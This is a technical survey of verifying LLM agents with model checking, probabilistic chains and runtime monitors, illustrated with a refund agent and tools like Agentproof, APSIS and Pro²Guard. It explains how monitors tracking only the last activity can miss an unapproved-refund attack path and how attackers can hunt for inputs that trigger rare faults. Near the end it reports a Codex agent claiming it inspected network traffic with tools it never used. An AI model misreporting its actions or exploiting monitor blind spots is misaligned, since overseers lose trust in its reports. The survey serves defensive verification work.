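Miller, Donaldson and Calder, in *Symmetry in Temporal Logic Model Checking*, describe the version used in the checker SPIN. In each state, the checker explores only a subset of the possible steps, called an ample set. Three conditions make this safe:

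- No step outside the set can interfere with a step inside it before the system takes one from inside.
- The steps in the set don't change anything that the rule mentions.
- The search doesn't go round a loop while it keeps postponing some other step.

The last condition is easy to overlook, but without it the checker can miss a fault. Suppose agent A can look up orders forever, returning to the same state each time, and agent B has a fault that pays 5,000 without approval. If the checker always explored A first and left B for later, it would find no new states and stop before B acted. Godefroid and Wolper described a related problem with infinite runs. A reduced model of two independent processes may contain an endless run of either one but no run in which both continue forever.

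Partial-order reduction preserves LTL formulas that don't depend on the exact number of steps, which rules out the operator "in the next step". It preserves the refund rule, but it may not preserve the formula that requires the flag to be "no" directly after a refund, because another agent's step may come in between. The verifier can avoid this problem by labelling each payment with the value of the flag after it, so that the formula concerns one step instead of two.

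Partial-order reduction doesn't shrink the model of a single refund agent, because the agent's eight symbols are alternatives, not concurrent events. With several agents, lookups and emails are usually independent, but steps that use a shared approval flag are not. The checker has to keep both orders of "A resets the flag" and "B reads the flag", because one of them leads to the unapproved payment of 5,000. Holzmann reports typical savings of 10% to 90% in memory and time. The best case was a leader election algorithm, where the reduction turned exponential growth into linear growth.

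SPIN also lets the verifier declare a sequence of steps indivisible, which removes the states in between. Holzmann warns that the verifier then has to show by other means that this can't hide errors. In the refund agents, declaring "read the flag, then pay" indivisible would hide the fault that the shared flag causes. The declaration is justified only if the deployed code holds a lock from when it reads the flag until it resets it.

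### Searching the same model differently

Other methods leave the finite model as it is and change how the checker stores or explores it. They preserve whatever the model had.

**Decision diagrams.** In *Symbolic Model Checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992) represent a set of states as one symbolic object instead of a list. A common form is the binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the state in which identical parts are merged. If each of the ten orders may or may not have had a refund, regardless of everything else, the diagram omits the refunded flags, so 24,576 states take no more space than 24.

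The diagram's size depends heavily on the order of its questions. To test whether two 27-bit order numbers are equal, a diagram that compares them bit by bit needs 81 questions. A diagram that covers the whole first number before the second needs a separate branch for each possible first number, and so more than 134 million questions. Miller and colleagues note that finding the best order is NP-complete, so tools rely on rules of thumb.

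**Bounded checking.** A solver can look for a violation within k steps without listing any states. It receives the formula

Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₁) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

where Bad(sᵢ) means that the step into sᵢ broke the rule. Any solution is a counterexample. For the harness that skips the approval check after a malformed reply, the solver finds nothing with k = 1 and finds the fault with k = 2. If it finds nothing with k = 50, the rule may still fail at step 51.

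Induction can close this gap. The solver also has to prove that k consecutive good states, starting from any state, can't lead to a bad one. For the cap on each order's total, suppose the harness tests the sum in one step and adds the amount in the next. With k = 1 the proof fails, because the solver may start just before the addition with a total of 60 and an amount of 60. With k = 2 the sequence also includes the test, which would have rejected that amount, so the proof succeeds. The proof covers amounts with any number of decimals, and nobody has to supply the predicate "total plus amount above 100". Some other proofs fail at every k because the solver can always start from states that the agent can't reach, so the verifier has to exclude those states with an extra condition.

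**Checking components separately.** The refund agent has 20 states and the payment service has 50, so together they have up to 1,000, but the verifier can check each component separately. The check of the harness assumes that the service pays only what the harness requests, and the check of the service must prove this. If an assumption is left unproved, the combined result may not hold. The remaining deadlocks in TraceFix's verified protocols occurred because the check assumed that agents followed their written order, but no code enforced that order.

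Circular assumptions need care when a rule says that something must eventually happen. Suppose agent A will reply if B writes first, and B will write if A replies first. Both agents keep their promises even if neither ever sends anything.

SPIN can save memory by storing the recurring parts of states once and referring to them by number. This loses no information, and in one of Holzmann's runs it cut memory by 62% and added about 15% to the running time. A more drastic option keeps only two bits per state. On a protocol with 427,000 states, it covered nearly all of them with 1% of the usual memory. However, it can treat a new state as one already visited and skip it, so a search that finds no errors is good evidence, but not proof, that there are none.

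### What to try first

Small models often need no reduction. Holzmann checked a process scheduler with at most 300 reachable states, and SPIN showed within seconds that a proposed repair had left the original fault in place. If the plain model is too large, a sensible order is:

1. **Run a bounded check.** It needs no changes to the model, and many faults in retry or approval code appear within a few steps.
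2. **Delete what nobody reads.** Logs, unused history and unlimited counters are the commonest reason for a search that never ends, and removing them is exact.
3. **Replace forwarded text with tokens or origin labels.** The verifier has to read the harness to confirm that it never inspects the text, and should give the developer a list of the fields that must stay that way.
4. **Declare symmetric types.** This takes a few lines if the tool supports it, and the tool can reject a program that breaks the symmetry.
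5. **Switch on partial-order reduction** if several agents run at once and the rule doesn't use "next".
6. **Try decision diagrams or induction** if the state space is still too large.
7. **Split the system into components** last, because somebody has to write and maintain the assumptions. Partition refinement fits here, to shrink each component before the verifier combines it with the others.

Merging symbols can wait until the number of transitions is a problem, since separate symbols make counterexamples easier to read.

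After each hand-made reduction, the verifier should put a known fault back into the harness, such as the missing approval check after a malformed reply, and run the checker again. If the two-step counterexample no longer appears, the reduction has removed real behaviour.

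## What changes when the abstraction is learned from runs of the agent?

All the finite models so far let the language model return any symbol at any call. The verifier can instead learn what the language model does, by querying it in each state or by recording runs of the agent, and build the findings into the finite model. The verifier can then answer questions that the earlier models can't settle, such as how often a customer's run will fail. But these answers hold only if future runs resemble the ones the verifier observed.

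### Markov chains and probability queries

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each step, where the probabilities out of each state add up to 1. Suppose the shop's logs show that 2% of the refund agent's calls to the language model return malformed output, 20% end the run with an answer or a refusal, and the other 78% let the run continue. The shop wants to know how often a run ends because of a third malformed output. Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be the chance of this from retry counts 0, 1 and 2:

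x₂ = 0.02 × 1 + 0.78 × x₂
x₁ = 0.02 × x₂ + 0.78 × x₁
x₀ = 0.02 × x₁ + 0.78 × x₀

The first equation gives x₂ = 0.02/0.22 = 1/11. The others then give x₁ = 1/121 and x₀ = 1/1,331, so about one run in 1,331 ends this way. A question about the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is called a reachability query, written P(**F** unsafe). Probabilistic model checkers such as Storm and PRISM solve equations like these for much larger chains.

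The chain also rules out the endless order lookups that violated **F** done under the arbitrary model. Every call has at least a 20% chance of ending the run, so an endless run has probability zero and the average run takes at most five calls.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choices. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action has outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose the employee says yes to 30% of the refund agent's questions, whatever they are. The chance that the agent ever gets an approval depends on what the language model does, so a model checker reports the lowest and highest values over all possible choices. The minimum is 0, because the language model may never ask. The maximum is 1, because it may keep asking until the employee says yes. If the harness allowed only three questions per run, the maximum would fall to 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%. An MDP can therefore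 keep the assumption that the language model may choose any available action, and use measured probabilities for everything else.

Both kinds of model rely on the Markov assumption that the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current state (and, in an MDP, the action), not on how the system got there.

### Querying the language model in every state

A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state, and it turns an MDP into a Markov chain. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, use a language model as the policy. "Memoryless" means that its choice depends only on the current state. Their tool repeats four steps:

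1. An encoder describes the current state in a prompt.
2. The language model replies. A fixed random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same reply.
3. A parser extracts an action. If the reply contains no valid action, the parser substitutes a default or raises an error.
4. The tool adds every state to which the action can lead.

Once no new states appear, Storm computes the exact probability of reaching an unsafe state. The encoder and parser play the same role as the mapper in protocol learning, and the tool builds only the parts of the MDP that the language model's actions reach.

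Gross and colleagues tested small open models on three standard tasks and compared them with policies trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The figures are the chances of failure:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Walker on a frozen lake falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in five hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
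| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, which is consistent with a policy that always answers "up" at the top edge of the grid and slides sideways along it. Such a policy keeps the agent out of the water but never gets it to the goal, which is six moves away. A verifier should therefore also compute the probability of reaching the goal.

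Another reason for caution about DeepSeek's zero in the taxi task is that the parser's default may account for part of it. DeepSeek's chain has six states, and the language model produced two invalid actions. The refund agent's alphabet makes such cases visible by keeping `malformed` as a separate symbol.

Querying the language model takes most of the computing time. DeepSeek, which reasons at length before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake, while checking the reinforcement-learning policy took less than a second.

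The refund agent waits for the language model in only six of its 20 states. If its prompt contained only the approval flag and the retry count, six queries would determine its entire behaviour. The real prompt also contains the customer's email and the rest of the transcript, and any change in that text may change the reply. Even for a memoryless agent, the query results hold only for one prompt template, one seed and one version of the language model.

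### Following the generation of text

A language model's reply is random unless the developer fixes the seed. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, treat every token as a step in a Markov chain, with the text so far as the state. At each step, their tool, LLMchecker, keeps the most likely next tokens until they cover a chosen share of the probability or there are k of them. It groups all other tokens into one terminal state.

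In one test, Mistral-7B continued the phrase "The player won because" for five tokens. At each step, LLMchecker kept enough tokens to cover 80% of the probability, up to a maximum of 15. The resulting chain had about 255,000 states and took about 13 hours to build and check. The probability of text that leaned towards men was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for women.

These figures are lower bounds. If each step keeps only 80% of the probability, five steps may keep as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the 15-token limit can reduce this further. The pooled states can therefore hold two thirds of the probability, and some of the text they stand for may mention men. For a safety rule, the verifier should count the pooled states as unsafe, which gives an upper bound.

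The loss grows with the length of the text. If each step keeps 90% of the probability, a 30-token refund call might retain only 4%, although the real loss would usually be smaller because tokens such as field names are nearly certain. Keeping more tokens adds states. When Gross and colleagues raised k from 9 to 32,000 for a two-token continuation by Gemma-2B, the number of states rose from 499 to 9,637 and the result changed from 0.4% to 0.5%.

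The result also applies to a single prompt. Replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" made male-leaning text much more likely than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock", and customers can phrase a refund request in far more ways than these four.

### Learning a chain from recorded runs

*PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025; earlier called Pro²Guard) records an agent's runs and learns a Markov chain from them. A domain expert supplies the predicates that define the abstract states, and the tool counts how often one state follows another. In a household robot example, 31 of the 184 recorded steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" lead to "stove on", which gives a probability of 16.85%.

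Raw counts give every unseen step a probability of zero. Wang and Wei therefore add a small constant to each count, a technique called Laplace smoothing, but only for steps that the expert considers possible:

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded steps from state i to state j, nᵢ is the number of steps out of i, and kᵢ is the number of valid next states. Suppose the logs contain 100 steps out of a state with four valid successors, one of which never occurred. That successor gets a probability of 1/104, or about 1%. With 10,000 steps it would get about 0.01%. Smoothing keeps the step in the model, but since the step was never observed, its probability depends on the amount of data and the smoothing constant. If the expert wrongly rules out a step, its probability stays at zero however much data the tool collects.

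While the agent runs, a monitor looks up the chance of remaining safe from the current state and intervenes if it falls below a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.9 and the chance is 0.86 when the robot is about to leave a lit stove, the monitor adds a warning to the language model's prompt. A stricter mode halts the run.

The household experiments used an agent built on GPT-4o-mini:

| Mode | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
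|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning in the prompt | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Strict halting | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The abstract reports a 93.60% reduction in unsafe behaviour and 80.4% of task completion retained, both relative to the agent without a monitor, but the two figures come from different modes. Halting the agent cut unsafe runs from 40.63% to 2.60%, which is the 93.60% reduction, but kept less than a fifth of the original task completion. The warning mode retained the 80.4%, with task completion falling from 59.38% to 47.74%, and reduced unsafe runs by 65.37%. A shop would probably find the warning more useful, although the language model may ignore it.

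### How many runs are enough?

Wang and Wei use a published bound on the number of samples. It aims for a chain whose probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, except with probability δ. Each state needs at least n recorded steps:

n ≥ (1.1 B)² × (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ′) × [¼ − (m − ⅔ε)²]

Here δ′ is δ divided by the number of states, and m is the largest distance between ½ and the observed share of any next state, so states that usually lead to the same next state need fewer samples. B measures how much small errors in single steps grow when the checker combines them into the chance of reaching a distant state.

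For a chain with 20 states, with ε and δ both at 5% and B equal to 1, a state that splits evenly between two successors needs about 1,600 samples, and a state that goes to the same successor 99% of the time needs about 270. If B is 10, both numbers are 100 times larger.

In Wang and Wei's worked example, the bound requires 1,087 samples, but they had only 400. Their other test domain was autonomous driving, where states tend to persist from one moment to the next and B is between 10⁷ and 10⁸. There they dropped smoothing and the general guarantee, and learned each chain from 30 runs. The monitor still gave useful warnings. At a threshold that raised no false alarms, it warned up to 15.84 seconds before a violation. The experiments are therefore evidence that the monitor helps, but they don't guarantee that its probabilities are accurate.

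Even with enough samples, the bound assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same source as future ones. A holiday sale could break this assumption by bringing the shop different customers. The monitor could also break it, because its warnings change the agent's behaviour. Wang and Wei collect the runs before deployment and don't update the chain afterwards.

### Choosing predicates from the logs

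Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, remove the need for an expert to write the predicates. Their tool records selected variables at each tool call and builds a decision tree, in which every branch tests a predicate such as "more than 0 files written" and every leaf is an abstract state. It selects the predicate that best predicts the agent's next tool, as measured by information gain:

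gain = H(before) − average H(after), where H = −Σ p log₂ p

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the next tool, and the average weights each branch by its number of records. Suppose the agent called `issue_refund` after half of 100 recorded states and `ask_human` after the other half, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the approval flag was yes in every state of the first group and no in every state of the second, testing the flag removes the uncertainty and gains 1 bit. A test that leaves both tools equally likely in each branch, such as whether the order number is even, gains nothing.

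A predicate that matters for safety may predict the next tool badly. For example, the agent may send the same confirmation email after a refund of 40 as after one of 5,000. Separating the two refunds then doesn't improve the tree's predictions, so they stay in one class, and the label `paid_large` is true of only part of it. The tree can also miss rare events. If 10 of 1,000 recorded states lead to an unusual tool and the rest to one ordinary tool, even a predicate that separates them perfectly gains only 0.08 bits, which may be below the learner's threshold for another split.

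The tool then builds an MDP whose actions are the agent's tools. It estimates probabilities from counts without smoothing and leaves out steps that never occurred in the observed runs. This suits anomaly detection, because a run with an unseen step has a likelihood of zero. For verification, it is the opposite of havoc, which allows every possible action. Koohestani and colleagues note that if a property holds in their model, it holds for all the observed runs, but the model may miss other runs.

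The prototype computes the highest chance of success and the lowest chance of failure over all tool choices. If the lowest chance of failure is high, that is a good warning, because even the best choices in the model are likely to fail. But the language model may choose badly, so a low value doesn't show that the agent is safe. A safety claim would need the highest chance of failure over all tool choices.

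*TriCEGAR* also describes a refinement loop like the one in predicate abstraction, but it tests a counterexample against the recorded runs instead of the program. A real fault that no run has triggered would therefore count as spurious. The probabilistic part of this loop doesn't exist yet. Koohestani and colleagues tested the rest on 1,000 ordinary synthetic runs and 1,000 with injected anomalies. The tool detected runs with an unusual length or an unusual ratio of reads to writes, but it raised many false alarms about the ratio, probably because some abstract states were too broad.

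### One state for each activity

The finite-state machines in *Automata from Agent Traces* use a simpler abstraction, in which the state is just the last activity. The refund agent's eight symbols would give nine states, including the initial one. If a coding agent searches, edits, searches again and runs the code, the two searches become one state and the machine gains a loop between searching and editing.

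A single machine built from the runs of four language models on customer-service tasks could replay every run from all four. This result gives some support to verifiers who expect the harness to matter more than the language model. The tools and tasks apparently determined which activities could follow which, although the four models may have chosen each activity at different rates.

A bound shows how many independent runs the method needs to observe every transition. If there are r transitions and each appears in a run with probability at least p, the method finds them all with probability 1 − δ after

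N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

runs. For the coding agent SWE-agent, with 51 transitions, p = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 693 runs. If the rarest transition appears in one run out of 10,000, it gives about 69,300. The verifier has to guess p, because nobody can measure the frequency of a transition that has never occurred.

The method also drops any transition it has seen exactly once, unless it is the only transition out of that state. This is reasonable for predicting ordinary behaviour, but it could make a safety check miss a serious violation, because the method might delete the only recorded payment of 5,000 without approval.

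Whether the machine could replay a run hardly helped predict if the run would succeed. Features based on the machine's probabilities, which measure how surprising each step was, did much better. On one customer-service dataset, they rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Prediction is weaker early in a run, at 66% for SWE-agent after a quarter of the steps.

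### When different histories share a state

Merging histories in an over-approximation can only add behaviours, but merging them in a Markov chain averages their transition probabilities, so the model checker's result can be too high or too low.

Suppose nine out of ten customers want one refund and the tenth wants three, which the agent pays one after another. Ten runs then contain 12 refunds, two of which are followed directly by another. In a Markov chain whose state is only the last symbol, the probability that a refund leads to another is therefore 2/12. The resulting estimate for three refunds in a run is (1/6)², or 2.8%, when the true figure is 10%. More data would not correct this error, because it comes from keeping only the last symbol in the state.

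Adding the number of refunds to the state corrects the error. One run in ten goes from the first refund to a second, and every such run goes on to a third, so the chain gives a 10% probability of a third refund. But adding information to the state divides the same data among more states, which makes each estimate less reliable. When *Automata from Agent Traces* used the last two activities instead of only the last one, failure prediction became slightly worse on average.

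Merged histories may also explain a strange result in the earlier version of Wang and Wei's paper. In a left turn across traffic with nobody ahead, the learned chain gave a slow or stationary car a 47.15% chance of eventually colliding, and a faster car 41.58%. Wang and Wei suggest hidden obstacles as a possible cause. The slow state may instead combine cars that are about to finish the turn safely with cars that are about to pull out in front of someone. Under either explanation, the figures don't show that driving faster is safer.

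A monitor can miss an attack for the same reason. If some runs in the logs contain `ask_human`, `lookup`, `refund_large` and others contain `email`, `lookup`, `answer`, a machine that tracks only the last activity also accepts `email`, `lookup`, `refund_large`. Each consecutive pair appears in the logs, so the monitor doesn't flag the run, even though the agent never asked the employee.

### Who decides which recorded runs were unsafe?

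A learned model needs labels as well as steps. For the refund rule, the harness can log the amount and the flag at each payment, and ordinary code can find the violations in the log. For rules that depend on what the text means, developers often ask a language model to judge each run, and the judge may see only a shortened record of the run.

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested seven language models as judges on runs from four benchmarks. They took judgements that were correct when the judge saw the full record, and then hid part of it in three ways:

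| What the judge no longer sees | Correct judgements that became wrong or missing |
|---|---|
| The individual steps inside a combined action | 31.0% |
| The work of a sub-agent, apart from its result | 30.9% |
| Most of the earlier history | 20.3% |

Restoring the hidden evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost judgements but lost 5.2% of those that had survived. In smaller tests on two benchmarks, repeating the question with the same shortened record recovered between 22.5% and 33.1%, so some losses came from unstable judgements and not only from missing evidence.

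The judge's method also affects how it fails. With combined actions, judges that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Judges that first had to identify their evidence gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% and no verdict in 24.0%. For labelling runs, a missing verdict does less harm than a wrong one, because a person can review the case.

Wrong labels matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 recorded runs are unsafe, and a judge flags all 10 but also flags 5% of the safe ones. About 60 runs are then labeled unsafe, and the learned chain's failure rate is about six times too high. Labeling the full transcripts before abstracting them is therefore better.

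### Combining measured frequencies with an exact harness

A learned model is unreliable for behavior that the logs don't contain. An output that occurs once in 10,000 calls has a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 recorded calls, but the shop should expect it about 100 times in a million calls. Attackers make the problem worse because they can search for an email that triggers the rare output and then send it every time. Runs with ordinary customers can't show how often that will happen, however many are recorded.

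The arbitrary model covers such cases, but the shop can't use it to judge which faults are urgent or whether a new language model is more reliable than the old one. Measured probabilities are better for setting retry limits, planning staffing and comparing versions, where an estimate is enough and nobody benefits from distorting it.

Because the harness's code is available, the verifier can model the harness's steps exactly and use the logs only to measure how often the language model returns each of the eight symbols in each of the six states where the harness calls it. In the harness that skips the approval check after a malformed reply, if 2% of first replies are malformed and 1% of the replies that follow request a refund above 100, one run in 5,000 starts with an unapproved large payment. There is an 82% chance that 1,000 recorded runs contain no such start, so a chain learned only from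 complete runs would probably miss the fault. An exact model of the harness includes the fault, and the verifier can use the measured frequencies to estimate how often ordinary customers would trigger it. For the safety check, the verifier should still allow all eight symbols in every state, even symbols whose measured frequency there is zero.

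## How much of the output do existing checking tools keep, and what have they found?

Most tools that check agents keep very little of what the language model writes, often just the step that comes next. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, search the graph of steps that a developer has laid out. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, search similar graphs for known kinds of mistake, with a tool named APSIS. AgentVerify, one of the model-checking systems that Dantas and colleagues review, works on events instead. The table compares these three with tools from earlier sections:

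| Tool | What survives of one output | Can it tell a refund of 40 from one of 5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentproof | The next edge in the graph | Only if they lead to different nodes |
| APSIS | The next edge | Only if they lead to different nodes |
| AgentVerify | The category, operation and resource of an event | No |
| TraceFix | The chosen branch and a message label | Only if their labels differ |
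| Pro²Guard and TriCEGAR | The predicates that an expert or a learner picked | Only if a predicate concerns the amount |
| The PocketFlow proof | The whole parsed action | Yes |

### Agentproof

In frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, the developer defines an agent as a workflow graph, much as in PocketFlow. A node can be a call to the language model, a tool, a human approval or a router that picks a branch. Agentproof reads this graph directly from four frameworks, so developers don't have to write a finite model by hand. A handwritten model of an email workflow with eight nodes takes about 60 lines in the input language of the model checker SPIN.

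Agentproof runs six structural checks, which are ordinary graph searches. They look for unreachable exits, loops with no way out, steps with nothing after them, routers with unconditional edges, tool nodes with no tool specified, and workflows without a human approval step. A stricter version of the last check deletes every human node and tests whether a path still leads from the start to a sensitive tool, which would mean the workflow can reach that tool without approval.

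Rules about the order of events need a second method, which multiplies the graph by an automaton. Agentproof compiles each rule into a small automaton that reads events one at a time and enters a violation state when they break the rule. A search then explores pairs (v, q), where v is a node and q is the automaton's state on arrival at v:

1. Start with the entry node and the automaton's initial state.
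2. At (v, q), feed v's event to the automaton, which moves to a state q′.
3. If q′ is the violation state, report the path that led there.
4. Otherwise, add (u, q′) for every node u that has an edge from v, and skip pairs already seen.

Suppose a refund workflow must send a confirmation email after each refund before it pays the next one. The automaton has three states: idle, waiting and violated. The graph has five nodes (start, router, refund, email and end), and the refund and email nodes both lead back to the router. The search finds the violating path start, router, refund, router, refund, in which the second refund occurs while the automaton is still waiting for the email. There are at most |V| × |Q| pairs of graph nodes and automaton states, where |V| is the number of nodes and |Q| the number of states, so this example has at most 15.

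Agentproof writes this rule as `refund -> F email`, which looks like the usual formula for "eventually" but is weaker. A workflow that pays once and ends without sending any email leaves the automaton in the "waiting" state, which doesn't count as a violation. So one of the sample policies, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, accepts a workflow that deploys once and never gets approval. The notation also has no operators for the past, so a developer who wants approval before a payment has to use the check that deletes human nodes. But that check passes a workflow in which the employee says no and a wrongly drawn edge leads to the payment anyway.

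The search treats every conditional edge as possible, whatever the router's condition says. This is the arbitrary model with edges as symbols, so the search covers every real path as long as Agentproof has read the graph correctly. It also causes false alarms. If a router sends refunds up to 100 straight to the payment node and larger ones to an employee, the human check reports the direct edge, even though no large refund takes it. The developer can remove the false alarm by using separate payment nodes for small and large refunds. But the check would then pass a router that compares the amount with 1,000 instead of 100, because the graph doesn't contain the comparison. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many false alarms come from impossible edges.

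Agentproof identifies human approval steps in the graph less reliably than other steps. In LangGraph, it looks for the word "human" in the step's name. It would miss a step named `manager_signoff` and raise a false alarm, and it could mistake `human_readable_summary` for an approval step, which may hide a missing approval.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves, some with known mistakes. Five had structural defects, including two dead ends and a brainstorming loop with no way out. Ten had no human approval step, although the authors concede that some of these were too low-risk to need one. The automaton search, with 15 rules, never explored more than 24 pairs. It flagged one missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not triggered. Because the authors chose the defects, these counts show that the tool can find such faults, but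 not how common they are.

The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on artificial graphs with 5,000 nodes. Dantas and colleagues attribute this speed to the automaton search, but the timing covers only the structural checks. They give the lowest of their four certainty ratings to the claim that such checks find defects in under a second, because it rests on a single study.

### AgentVerify and the difference between a log and an agent

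AgentVerify records more about each event: its category (memory, tool, external skill or person), its operation (read, write, invoke or confirm) and its resource (the tool's name or the memory address). It leaves out the amount of a refund, so refunds of 40 and 5,000 both become "tool, invoke, `issue_refund`". A verifier can therefore require approval for every refund, but it can't limit that requirement to refunds above 100.

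AgentVerify's developers tested it on 15 synthetic scenarios in which an agent with 15 tools either broke a rule or didn't. Its log analyser scored 13 out of 15 (86.67%). The nearest baseline, which checks conditions before and after each action separately, scored 12. The one-scenario difference is not statistically significant, and Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias. AgentVerify's live monitor did much worse than the log analyser because some violations stretched over more steps than the monitor could track.

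Dantas and colleagues list AgentVerify as model checking before execution, yet the score of 13 comes from logs of finished runs. The analyser turns one log into a transition system with a single path and checks the rule on that whole path, but it doesn't explore what else the agent could have done. For example, the refund harness skips the approval check after a malformed reply. If the log contains no malformed reply, the analyser correctly reports that the run obeyed the refund rule, and the fault in the code goes undetected. If the log contains the unapproved payment, the analyser finds it only after the money has been paid. This is useful for an audit, but a claim about all runs requires a model of the harness.

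### APSIS and bugs from real projects

APSIS starts from mistakes that developers reported. Chen, Li and colleagues collected 861 reports from 13 frameworks and classified 783 of them as workflow bugs, or faults in how the steps fit together. Only about a quarter were visible in the shape of the workflow graph. The rest depended on what the steps do, for example when two steps overwrite the same variable.

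APSIS therefore adds labels to the graph. They record which inputs a step needs, which shared variables it reads and writes, and how each variable merges simultaneous writes. Twelve detectors then look for patterns. One of them reports a shared variable c under this condition:

fire(c) ⇐ chan(c), reducer(c, lastValue), concurrentW(c)

In words, c is a shared variable that keeps only the last value written, and two steps may write to it concurrently. APSIS counts two steps as concurrent if neither can reach the other in the graph. Steps on alternative branches of a router meet this condition even though only one branch runs, so the detector can raise a false alarm.

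For routers, APSIS works out every target that the code can name before the workflow runs and, like Agentproof, lets the router choose any of them. If it can't work out where an edge leads, it assumes that the edge is unsafe. APSIS matches patterns and doesn't explore states, so a clean report means only that none of its twelve detectors fired.

The main test used 135 buggy workflows, each reduced from a real issue report, and their repaired versions. APSIS flagged 84% of the buggy ones, about 113, and wrongly flagged 8% of the repaired ones, about 11. Without the labels it would have missed another 46 bugs. The frameworks' own validators caught none. Three language models that read the source code flagged between 77% and 88% of the buggy workflows, but also between 49% and 67% of the repaired ones. That many false alarms would make them tiresome to use as an automatic check before each release.

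The 84% somewhat overstates performance because Chen and colleagues kept a report for the test only if the bug left a trace in the workflow's static description. The figure doesn't cover bugs that leave no such trace.

In a second, more persuasive test, APSIS searched more than 40 maintained open-source projects and found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 repositories. Maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. The count leaves out any warnings that maintainers rejected, so the false-alarm rate on real projects is unknown.

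About half of the 36 bugs concern shared data, and several resemble faults in the refund agent. In OctoBot, runs stored the identifier of the conversation awaiting approval in one shared slot, so an approval could resume the wrong run. With the same bug in a refund system, an employee might approve 150 for one customer and release 5,000 to another. One of CopilotKit's loops had no limit of its own and could end only when the language model set a flag. Under the arbitrary model, that loop violates **F** done, as the endless order lookups did.

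Structural mistakes may be less common in workflows that language models write. In Lean4Agent, Wang and colleagues found that modern models make so few of these mistakes that parts of the checker were hard to evaluate except through case studies.

### Which bugs need a finer alphabet?

A checker needs only a few symbols to detect the bugs that APSIS found. In LangChain, for example, a router uses the language model's reply to select whether to run a tool, stop, or call the model again. It calls the model again when every requested tool call already has a result, perhaps because other code supplied a cached one. In the default configuration, the graph had no edge for that choice, so the program crashed. A checker can find this bug without tracking the tools' names or arguments. It only has to distinguish three classes of reply: those with no tool calls, those with calls still waiting for results,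 and those whose calls all have results.

Other bugs depend on more of the reply. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, read 3,037 well-discussed issues from Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. In 2,782 of them, the fault did not depend on any particular reply from the language model. (People report harness bugs to harness developers, so this doesn't show that language models are rarely to blame.) The other 255 appeared only after certain replies, and they fall roughly into five groups according to what a finite model would need:

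| What sets off the bug | Reports | What the finite model needs |
|---|---|---|
| The reply has the wrong format, is empty, or uses an unknown tool or argument name | 72 | `malformed`, perhaps split into several symbols |
| The action is valid, but the harness can't coordinate, end or recover from it | 23 | An ordinary tool symbol and free outcomes such as a timeout |
| An argument has an unexpected value | 62 | Predicates on arguments |
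| The conversation or a tool result is too long | 11 | A predicate on length |
| The language model ignores an instruction or makes a false statement | 87 | Usually a judgement about meaning |

A coarse alphabet is thus enough for most workflow bugs, but for only 95 of the 255 that depend on the reply.

Some of the 62 argument bugs involve arguments that a schema would map to `malformed`. In CrewAI, a model left out the name of the coworker to ask, and the harness passed the missing value to code that required text. In other cases the argument is valid. A model in Gemini-CLI wrote a commit message (the note saved with a code change) and put backticks around part of it. The harness pasted the message into a shell command. A shell runs text between backticks as a separate command, so those words vanished from the message.

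If the alphabet has one symbol for this action, `commit`, and the finite model gives it a single effect, saving the change, the checker can't find the fault or the worse one in which the text between the backticks deletes files. The predicate "the message contains a backtick" splits `commit` in two, and the class with backticks needs the same unlimited effects as `run_shell`. A complete model also needs predicates for the shell's other special characters. The developer can more simply pass the message to the program without a shell, and then one symbol is enough.

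Some predicates have to relate an argument to the outside world. Gemini-CLI's editing tool replaces an exact piece of text in a file. In one report, the language model kept supplying text that wasn't in the file, and the agent kept reading the file, retrying and failing until it hit a limit or the user gave up. The predicate here is "the text occurs in the file", which compares the argument with stored data, as "total plus amount above 100" did for refunds.

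The effect of a bad argument depends heavily on the harness. In LangChain, 11 of the 12 argument bugs ended in a crash because the tool's error stopped the program. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the language model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 argument bugs led to retry loops. A verifier therefore can't reuse one harness's steps for another, even if both have the same alphabet.

The last group is the hardest for any of these tools to detect, because 72 of its 87 bugs produced no error. In one, Codex said it had opened a browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic, although it had no access to those tools and the log contained no such calls. The harness received a normal final message, which α would map to `answer`.

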